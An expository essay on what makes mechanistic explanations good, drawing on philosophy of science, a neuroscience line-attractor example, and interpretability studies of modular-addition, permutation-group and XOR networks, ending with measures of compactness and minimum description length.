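# What makes a mechanistic explanation good: compactness, generalisation and checkability

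## What is a mechanistic explanation?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing the system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. Biologists explain how DNA is copied this way, and neuroscientists explain how one nerve cell signals to another. In the seventeenth century, Descartes and Boyle hoped to trace every change in nature to bits of matter pushing on one another. The modern version comes mostly from the "new mechanists", philosophers of science who, towards the end of the twentieth century, began to study closely the explanations that biologists and neuroscientists give one another. Their concept of a mechanism is more permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism may involve chance, run in loops, and have parts scattered widely through the system.

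More recently, computer scientists have taken the same approach to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, under the name mechanistic interpretability. Nobody designs a network's inner workings, which emerge from automated training, but researchers can inspect every number inside it. A single behaviour of a network or a brain can have many mechanistic descriptions, and some of the true ones are useless. What makes one description better than another is a question for neuroscience and philosophy as much as for computer science.

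### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their example is the chemical synapse. One neuron releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and so change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while diffusing and binding are activities. The organisation includes the closeness of the two cells, without which diffusion would not work. On this view, a complete description covers every step from start to finish and names the activity that leads from each step to the next.

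Other definitions followed, and the philosopher Stuart Glennan reduced them to a minimal one, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. This definition drops the requirement of regularity, so a mechanism may work only once. It also ties every mechanism to a phenomenon, so we can speak of mechanisms for particular things the brain does, but not of the mechanism of the brain. The choice of phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism.

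Many things inside a system are not working parts of its mechanism. *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* (Couch, 2023) gives the example of a chemical that someone introduces into a neuron without affecting how the neuron operates. Carl Craver, one of the new mechanists, proposed a test: a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Some philosophers think the test is incoherent because nobody can change a whole without already changing some of its parts. Most experimenters rely on the less contested half anyway, changing a part and observing how the whole behaves.

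The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates organisation by contrasting a sandpile with a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, so shuffling them doesn't change it, whereas shuffling the parts of the clock stops it from working.

### Why predicting is not explaining

Something can predict an outcome well without explaining it. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm, but the barometer does not help cause the storm. Similarly, one can calculate a flagpole's height exactly from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but neither explains why the pole is that tall.

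A statistical association is not by itself a mechanistic explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of ice cream sales, which are high on days with shark attacks, probably because hot weather drives both. Similarly, blood flow in the brain increases while a person performs a mental task. The increase is a useful sign of where to look for the mechanism, but it does not show that the blood itself carries out the task.

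The distinction has practical consequences for AI systems. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A standard tool for explaining such errors highlights the region of the image that most influenced the answer, which here would be the label. Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that this leaves open why the label influenced the answer more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding helps explain the mistake and makes it possible to predict similar mistakes with other labels on other objects.

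### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Scientists usually express their explanations as models, such as equations, diagrams or computer programs. In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M) requirement to distinguish explanatory models from those that merely fit the data. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components.

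Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse illustrate the requirement. They fitted curves to voltage changes in the giant nerve fibre of a squid, and the equations matched the data very well. Craver later argued that the equations were not a full mechanistic explanation, because terms such as "activation" stood for nothing anyone had identified in the cell. Other philosophers thought him too strict. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, report that all sides agree the model is mechanistic if its variables stand for subunits of the channels that let ions through the cell membrane. The equations and their predictions are the same with or without this mapping, but the mapping makes the model mechanistic.

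According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 3M requires only that a model convey some information about the underlying mechanism. The encyclopedia rejects the common reading of 3M as a demand for as much detail as possible. 3M sets a minimum standard and does not rank the models that meet it.

### The parts of a neural network

To apply any of this to networks one needs to know what their parts are. The basic part is the unit (or artificial neuron), which takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols, for unit *i* on input *x*:

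nᵢ(x) = N[ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼ(x) + b ]

The multipliers aⱼᵢ are called weights. Training sets them and the constant b, which then stay fixed. The outputs nᵢ(x) are called activations, and they vary with the input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes input from the ones before it. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head calculates how relevant the other available positions are and brings in information from them in proportion to their relevance.

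Single units are often poor candidates for the working parts of a network, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for one property of the input, such as being in French. Features can't be observed directly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they can observe. A popular way to find features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This method assumes that features add together and that only a few are active at a time, so the dictionary will be misleading where that is false. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries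 out one behaviour.

Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for saying that a pattern in a network represents a property, such as a text being in French, and does not merely occur alongside it. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, so that one could read the property off it. Second, the network must use that information, so performance on the relevant task should drop if researchers remove it. Third, the pattern must be capable of being wrong, so transplanting it from a French text into the processing of an English one should make the network mistakenly treat the English as French. The removal and the transplant are both interventions, meaning deliberate changes to a component to see what follows.

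### Can a network explain a brain?

Cao and Yamins argue that a network can satisfy 3M as a model of a brain, even though its units have no ion channels and it runs on silicon. Neuroscientists who record firing rates have already chosen to ignore most of the biology, and a network unit and a neuron are comparable when described at the level of firing rates. Cao and Yamins add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++.

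One condition is that the model be runnable, meaning that it produces the behaviour when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. A diagram with one box per brain area fails this condition because it can't take a photograph and output the word "dog". The other condition, according to Cao and Yamins, is that the model should map onto a brain using the same kind of mapping needed between two animals' brains, and no looser. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so neuroscientists who compare animals commonly predict each neuron's activity in one animal from a weighted sum of the activity of neurons in the corresponding area of another.

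These conditions exclude some models that predict well. Researchers have trained a seven-layer network to reproduce how a single cortical neuron turns input into output, and it does well on new data, but its layers correspond to nothing in the cell. Treating the whole network as a single box would force a match, but the model could then no longer be run. In contrast, Cao and Yamins accept certain image-recognition networks as mechanistic models of the visual pathway in primates. Later layers of these networks predict about half of the variance in neural responses in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of that pathway. Intermediate and early layers best match intermediate and early brain areas.

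How much this shows depends on the mapping, because a more flexible mapping makes a good fit easier to get, and a weighted sum of many units is flexible. Cao and Yamins concede that no experiment had yet recorded enough neurons to establish that weighted sums are the right way to map one animal to another, and they think something stricter is probably right for early visual areas. If so, someone will have to redo the comparisons.

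### Holding the eyes still

The examples so far have been fragments of explanations. A complete one, from neuroscience, explains how the eye holds its position after it moves. When a person looks to the left and keeps looking there, the eye muscles have to pull steadily against tissue that would otherwise swing the eye back to the centre. But the command that moved the eye was a burst of nerve impulses lasting a fraction of a second, so something must turn that burst into a lasting signal. Neurons in the brainstem carry such a signal. Each fires at a steady rate for as long as the eye stays put, and the rate differs for each position.

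The puzzle is that a neuron's response to a brief input fades quickly, within perhaps a tenth of a second. Sebastian Seung, in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), described a solution in which the neurons excite one another just enough to replace what leaks away. A one-variable version shows the principle. Let r be the activity of the group, τ the time over which it would fade unaided, w the strength of the feedback and I the incoming burst:

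τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I

After the burst ends, I is zero and the activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is 0.1 seconds, the signal disappears almost at once without feedback (w = 0), lasts about twenty seconds with w = 0.995, and does not fade at all with w = 1. When w = 1, each new burst adds to the activity already there, so the activity is a running total of the bursts, as an eye-position signal has to be.

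The firing rates of many neurons can be represented as a single point in a space with one dimension per neuron. With suitable connections, this space contains a line of points at which the activity stays constant, one for each eye position. This line is called a line attractor. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, while activity that a burst moves along the line stays at its new position.

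This explanation fits the definition, with neurons as the parts, mutual excitation as the activity, and feedback of a particular strength as the organisation. It can also be tested, because damage to some of the neurons should weaken the feedback and make the eyes drift back towards the centre after every movement. Monkeys with lesions in this region do show that drift, although almost any account in which those cells store eye position would predict the same. One difficulty is that the feedback strength has to be right to within about half a percent, and it is hard to see how real synapses would manage that unless some further process keeps adjusting it.

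### Adding on a clock

The other example comes from a network small enough to analyse completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and, much later in training, began to answer the others correctly.

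What it had arrived at was trigonometry. The network turns each input number a into the values cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113, for only five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). This amounts to placing the number on a circle, and it takes care of the wrapping round, because 113 steps always lead back to the start. The attention heads bring the information about a and b together, and they and the next layer of units combine it according to the identities from school:

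cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, roughly the sum of cos(ω(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so their sum is as large as possible.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but using five makes the right answer easier to distinguish from a candidate that is off by one. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and that candidate scores 0.998, so a little noise would hide the difference. With the five frequencies above, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

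Nanda and colleagues supported their explanation with several kinds of evidence. They analysed the weights as waves and found little apart from a handful of frequencies. Removing any one of the important frequencies made the network markedly worse, while removing all the unimportant ones together did not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this explanation as faithful in a demanding sense, because its intermediate steps match the network's own activations layer by layer. A weaker standard would require only the same final answers. They add that some other explanations in the field do less well on this test. By the standard of Machamer and colleagues, this explanation also has a gap. The identities require multiplying cosines together, but the units that do much of the multiplication can only add and set negative values to zero. The researchers showed that the products are present, but largely left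 open how these units produce them.

### The full trace

Another explanation of the same network, the full trace, has no gaps. It lists every arithmetic step the network performs on a given input, from the first multiplication to the final score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one, and it is also a formal proof that the input leads to the output, since anyone can check every step.

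Judging by the addition network's layer sizes, its trace contains roughly a quarter of a million multiplications for one pair of numbers, and over three billion for all 12,769 pairs. The trace meets the definition of a mechanistic explanation because it has parts, activities and organisation. It passes 3M trivially, since each variable in it is the value of a network component and so corresponds to that component. It is also more faithful than the account in terms of sines and cosines, which is approximate. But somebody who read all three billion lines would learn only that 100 and 50 give 37, which they already knew, and not that the network's computation involves circles. A patient reader could find the circles by analysing the trace, but the explanation would then come from that analysis, with the trace as its data.

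Cao and Yamins could deny that the trace is an explanation at all, since they require an explanatory model to be mechanistic and also intelligible, meaning that a person can reason with it. But whether the trace is a bad explanation or not an explanation, it is true and complete, so a good explanation needs more than truth and completeness. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several rival lists of what else it needs, and four of the proposed criteria matter most here.

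An explanation is compact if it is short compared with what it explains, in bits or some other stated measure. It generalises if it stays correct on inputs, interventions or systems other than those it was built from. It is feasible to discover if someone can find it with the time, data and interventions they have. It is checkable if someone who did not produce it can establish whether it is right or wrong. The full trace of a small network is easy to find and check, but it is a bad explanation because it compresses nothing and covers only the inputs it lists.

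## If several explanations fit the same system, what should decide between them?

Choosing between two short, plausible mechanisms for the same network is harder than rejecting the full trace, which nobody defends as a good explanation. In 2023, researchers proposed two such mechanisms for small networks trained to multiply permutations, a task closely related to addition modulo 113, and had evidence for both.

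### Matrices or cosets?

A permutation is a rearrangement, and there are 120 ways to rearrange a row of five cards. Doing one permutation and then another always has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The order matters, because reversing the row and then swapping the first two cards gives a different result from swapping first and then reversing. The network receives two permutations and has to pick their product from the 120 candidates. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine in this way a group. The numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 also form a group.

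The network has a single hidden layer. Given permutations x and y, its score for a candidate answer z is

f(z | x, y) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Unit *i* adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. Whatever survives the ReLU then raises or lowers each candidate's score by an amount that depends on z. The question is how the trained numbers make the right product score highest.

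In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of the group assigns a square matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy) for every x and y. In their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. The trace is largest when z = xy. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(ω(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm from the addition network is a special case.

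The evidence looked strong. Traces from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and deleting the rest of the variance did not hurt performance. The weights that read in the permutations varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, exactly as many as those two representations need.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and concluded that they do not multiply matrices, except in a trivial one-by-one case. In their account, each unit runs a simple test on the product, such as whether it takes the first card to fifth place. That happens only if one permutation sends the first card to the place from which the other sends a card to fifth. The unit gives the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation and the opposite values for the other,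 so the two numbers cancel if the places match. If they don't cancel, the product cannot take the first card to fifth place, and the network raises the scores of the candidates that don't take it there. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but other units with the signs reversed detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify any permutation. The permutations that pass a given test form a coset.

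Stander and colleagues examined 228 networks, some of which multiplied permutations of six objects. Sorting the permutations into cosets accounted for some of the variation in the input to over 99% of the units, and for almost all of it in the great majority. Removing the units that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. They could also use cosets to explain much of the evidence for the rival matrix account. They argued that the scores correlate with the traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that the product and the candidate share, and that count rises and falls with the trace. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also improved the networks, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

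### A third account, and a test of all three

A year later Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on the five-object task and found structure that both groups had missed. The main representation consists of matrices that act on four-dimensional vectors. In that four-dimensional space there are five evenly spaced vectors that every one of the matrices merely shuffles among themselves. On this vector account, each unit corresponds to an ordered pair (b, b′) of the five vectors, and the 25 pairs together compute

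f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

where a is a fixed vector and the sum runs over all pairs. When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that moves nothing, so its matrix leaves b′ alone. The largest products are then those of a vector with itself, and these drop out because b − b′ is zero. For a wrong answer, some large products meet multipliers above zero, and the minus sign turns them into a penalty. The two inputs and the candidate enter the formula only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so if the right answer wins for one pair of inputs, it wins for all of them.

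The vector account shows that both earlier groups were partly right. The numbers a unit adds fit the vector account if and only if they have both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed. Neither earlier account explained how the units work together. The vector account also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation far more often than another. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common one needs a set of five vectors and so 25 units, while the other needs ten vectors and so 100 units.

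To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an account to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer wins. It then calculates how far the real network's scores can stray from the ideal. Where the margin is larger than the possible error, the real network must also be right. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.20 seconds and gave its true accuracy, which was 100% on average. The program based on the vector account took 0.75 seconds per network and guaranteed 50.4% on average, with guarantees near 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest. Inspection showed that 55 of the 100 networks fitted the vector account, and the mean guarantee for those was 91.7%. The program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every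 network. The matrix account had no separate program, and it leaves the step in which the ReLU multiplies matrices as a black box.

The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal account into a program, and they concede that they may have made some needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They were also promoting a rival account. But the coset account does have gaps. Many different choices of numbers would cancel in the right places, including some that would make the network perform badly, and the account gives no way to tell which choices are good.

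Wu and colleagues' other finding is more damaging to the original case for cosets. Stander and colleagues had backed their account with interventions such as swapping the two sets of input weights, flipping signs and replacing the ReLU. These interventions can't support the account, because Wu and colleagues got the same results on networks where it must be false. Those networks add modulo 53, and because 53 is prime, the group has no cosets of the kind the account requires. Flipping one sign still reduced accuracy to zero, flipping both did no harm, and replacing the ReLU with the absolute value improved the network.

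The vector account has the best evidence, but for only about half the networks. All 100 networks have the matrix property and the coset property, so the older observations are more general, though they explain less. The networks that don't fit the vector account tend to have larger weights and higher error, and nobody has fully explained how they work.

### How common is the problem?

Neuroscientists had met a related problem twenty years earlier, which suggests that this dispute did not arise only because the mathematical task had unusually rich structure. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated a three-cell model of the circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and connection strengths, and about 450,000 (roughly 2%)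 produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals. Some of these had a strong connection where others had a weak one, so recording the rhythm cannot reveal which settings a particular animal has.

In the stomach circuit, many mechanisms produce the same behaviour, but a biologist who could measure every connection in one animal would know which mechanism it had. Researchers can already measure everything in an artificial network, yet several explanations may still fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

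Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One algorithm checks whether A or B is 1, then rules out the case where both are. Another checks separately for A without B and for B without A, and accepts either. Both produce the same outputs, and a mechanistic explanation should establish which one the network uses and where.

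One of the two usual approaches in interpretability is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, requiring the gates to be consistent with the unit's inputs and activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 each. Requiring perfect accuracy and a consistent interpretation was therefore not enough to single out one explanation.

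Several explanations can fit even a simple unit, such as one whose activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and AND if only those above 1.5 do. Both readings are consistent with every activation, but "the unit adds its inputs" describes the unit better than either.

Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. They usually test a proposed location by changing a group of units as if one step of the algorithm had come out differently, then checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. So the test ruled out neither algorithm and did not settle where either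 one was.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond four functions did not reduce them significantly further. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

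These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that makes no difference. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. The permutation task has 14,400 pairs and 120 candidate answers for each, which may be why researchers made progress on that dispute. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models, and the counts show that we can't assume an explanation is the only one that passes the usual tests.

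In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Criteria from the philosophy of science

Philosophers call this the problem of theory choice, and they have studied it mostly in physics. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collected criteria from four traditions and adapted them to neural networks.

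The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known list of criteria for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An accurate theory fits the data scientists already have, and a fruitful one fits data they didn't have when they devised it. Kuhn thought two scientists could accept all five criteria and still choose different theories, because the criteria can conflict and he offered no fixed way to weigh them.

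Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that a scientific explanation is a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. It may also be true that every member of a certain school board is bald, but that is a coincidence and explains nothing. Few explanations of neural networks would meet this standard, since the field has hardly any laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count an appeal to general principles in an explanation's favour but don't require it.

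Karl Popper demanded that a theory make predictions that could turn out false. The physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no one can adjust its details to fit whatever happens. Ancient astronomers could always rescue a failing model of the planets by adding another small circle, or epicycle, to an orbit. If a model can fit any observation this way, the observations it does fit give it little support.

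The Bayesian account starts from probability. An explanation makes some data more likely than others, and the more probable it made the data that actually occurred, the more those data support it. Write E for the explanation, x for the data used to build it, xᵢ for one item of those data and x_new for data collected later. The main definitions of Ayonrinde and Jaburi are then

Accuracy: Acc(E) = P(x | E)

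Precision: Prec(E) = the expected value of log P(x | E) over the data that could occur if E is true

Co-explanation: CoEx(E) = log [ P(x | E) / Πᵢ P(xᵢ | E) ]

Fruitfulness: Fruit(E) = P(x_new | E)

Precision is high when an explanation permits few outcomes, whether or not they occur. Co-explanation compares the joint probability of the data with the product of the probabilities of the individual items. It is positive when the explanation connects the observations.

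Suppose a network has produced ten binary outputs, all 1, and we have three explanations to compare. We use base-2 logarithms, so the units are bits.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Log accuracy | Log probability of the outputs taken singly | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output is a separate coin toss | 1/1024 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| All ten are equal, with either value equally likely | 1/2 | −1 | −10 | 9 |
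| All ten are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the explanation that all ten outputs are equal, each output by itself still has a probability of 1/2, and multiplying these probabilities gives 1/1024. The probability of the whole set is 1/2, which is 512 times higher. That is a gain of 9 bits, all from the claim that the outputs go together. The coin-toss explanation gains nothing, because it gives the whole set the same probability as multiplying the individual probabilities. The last row shows why co-explanation is not a score to maximise. The explanation that every output is 1 makes the data certain, but it gets no bits for co-explanation because each output is already certain by itself.

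Ayonrinde and Jaburi also turn Deutsch's idea into a formula. Let k(E) be the complexity of the explanation, for instance the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

An explanation is a local maximum if no explanation a few edits away has a higher score, where the score is log accuracy minus complexity, both in bits. Suppose adding an epicycle adds 5 bits of complexity. If it improves log accuracy by 3 bits, the score falls by 2 and the original is better. If it improves log accuracy by 8 bits, the score rises by 3, so the original was not a local maximum. The negative of this score is a description length, the number of bits needed to write down the explanation and then use it to encode the data.

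The formula counts only the data used to build the explanation, but Deutsch also thought that changing a good explanation should reduce its predictive power on new data. In addition, an explanation at a local maximum beats its close variants but may not beat distant rivals. The matrix and coset accounts differ by far more than a few edits, so both could be hard to vary, and the dispute between them would remain.

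Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the virtues that matter most once an explanation is mechanistic and falsifiable. They do so because counting virtues isn't enough. Even the full trace has many, including precision, consistency and falsifiability, but it compresses nothing and is easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight usually doesn't affect the network's performance.

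### How current methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded four methods of interpretability against a rubric with three levels.

Clustering sorts a network's inputs or activations into groups and uses the network's behaviour on a typical member of each group to predict its behaviour on the rest. It is falsifiable, and researchers can make it as simple as they like by using fewer groups. But it doesn't identify a mechanism, and it may predict poorly for unusual inputs.

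Sparse autoencoders do better on accuracy, and researchers routinely test them on data held back from training. They also partly satisfy co-explanation, because one dictionary of features must account for all the activations in a layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that the resulting explanations are hard to vary. Some features have almost no effect on the network's output, so the choice to include them in an explanation is arbitrary, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.

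Circuits rate highly for falsifiability and for matching the network under interventions. Their weakness is that researchers usually explain one task at a time. Circuits for related tasks are not rated any higher for sharing parts, and researchers have no general principle for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

Compact proofs, the method Wu and colleagues used for the permutation networks, seem the best way to decide. The method directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity, because a more accurate explanation gives a higher guarantee and a simpler one gives a faster program. But researchers still have to find the explanations by other means, and nobody yet knows how to make the method work for much larger networks.

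These grades are the judgement of two people using a rubric they wrote themselves, and Jaburi also co-authored the permutation study that used compact proofs. Their more specific complaints are easier to check than the overall ranking. Anyone can test whether removing a feature changes the output, or whether two published circuits share components.

### Signs of truth or matters of convenience?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. They cite the philosopher Samuel Schindler's work on theoretical virtues as evidence that the virtues they list meet this definition, but they don't test this on neural networks. The claim that these virtues indicate truth is more convincing for some than for others.

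It is strongest for accuracy. By Bayes's theorem, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are the prior odds times the ratio of their accuracies. The ten outputs therefore favour "all equal" over "separate coin tosses" by a factor of 512. The two explanations predict single outputs equally well, so the whole advantage comes from co-explanation. But this only helps when rival explanations differ in accuracy, and the XOR explanations all fitted perfectly.

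A precise explanation is more likely to be false than a vague one. Before the outputs are seen, the claim that all ten will be 1 cannot be more probable than the claim that all ten will be equal, because whenever the first is true, the second is too. If a precise explanation's predictions succeed, it gains more support than a vague one would, but that support comes from the successful predictions and not from precision alone.

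Choosing the simpler explanation also assumes that the systems under study tend to have simple mechanisms. The permutation networks offer a little evidence for this. Wu and colleagues found that the networks more often learned representations that needed fewer vectors, and fewer vectors need fewer units. Given two accounts of such a network, there is some reason to favour the one whose mechanism uses fewer units. But this was one family of small networks, and a mechanism with few units need not have a short description. Evolution may also have given brains different tendencies from those that training gives networks.

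Fruitfulness, or success in predicting new results, is intuitively the best criterion, because nobody can tailor an explanation to results they haven't seen. But the coset account made correct predictions about interventions on networks where it could not possibly be true. A successful prediction is strong evidence for an explanation only when its rivals would have led to a different prediction.

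Researchers could, in principle, test directly whether more virtuous explanations are more often true. They could build artificial networks whose mechanisms they know, then have judges who don't know the mechanisms assess several explanations of each network. Without such results, it is safer to treat the virtues other than accuracy as reasonable grounds for preferring an explanation than as measured signs of its truth.

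### Does it matter if several explanations survive?

Some philosophers would say that it is a mistake to demand a single explanation. Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein argued that what makes an explanation good depends on what people want it for. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a network, it does no harm that a different one would serve equally well. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. People may also want one right answer partly because they find unresolved alternatives uncomfortable.

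Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, and it does resolve some cases, because explanations of different behaviours, or at different levels of detail, can all be correct. They excluded such cases from their experiments by holding the behaviour and the method of simplification fixed, so the explanations they compared were direct rivals.

Whether the choice between explanations matters depends on what they will be used for. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's outputs needs no mechanism, because a four-row table lists them all. People want a mechanism when they intend to predict what a network will do on untested inputs, or to change the network. The physicists' two formulations predict the same results for every experiment, but nobody has shown that rival explanations of a network make the same predictions for every new input or alteration. An engineer might find one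 of the 85 circuits, take it for the only one, and cut it to stop the network from computing XOR, but another circuit could still compute it. The engineer's explanation would have described the first circuit accurately, but it would not have been enough to stop the computation.

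## How is the compactness of an explanation measured?

The formula for how hard an explanation is to vary subtracts the explanation's complexity, k(E), from its log accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure complexity, which can rank the same explanations differently.

### Three measures of simplicity

An explanation is more parsimonious the fewer entities it posits. By this measure, a circuit of four units is simpler than a circuit of five. But people often disagree about what to count as an entity, and a count treats a complicated entity the same as a simple one. For example, no account of the brain would be more parsimonious than one that describes the whole brain as a single entity that produces all of a person's behaviour.

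Compactness is measured by description length, the number of bits it takes to state the explanation in a particular language to someone with particular background knowledge. Specifying one of 113 equally likely answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. If some answers are likelier than others, the most efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an answer with probability p, so likelier answers get shorter codes.

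Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the object:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed computer and p is any program for it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a low K, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

No program can calculate K(x) for every string x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, calculate K for each, and print the first whose K exceeds some threshold. With a threshold far larger than its own length, that longer program would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), so researchers can show that a description is short, but generally not that it is the shortest.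 In practice, they choose a code and count the bits the description takes up in that code.

### Bits for the explanation and bits for the rest

A short explanation may be short because it leaves most of the data unexplained. The minimum description length principle therefore adds two costs:

L(x) = L(E) + L(x | E)

L(E) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation E, and L(x | E) is the number needed to state the corrections that recover the data x from it. Their sum is the length of a two-part code for the data. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while an explanation with a clause for every oddity in the data is long but needs few. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest sum.

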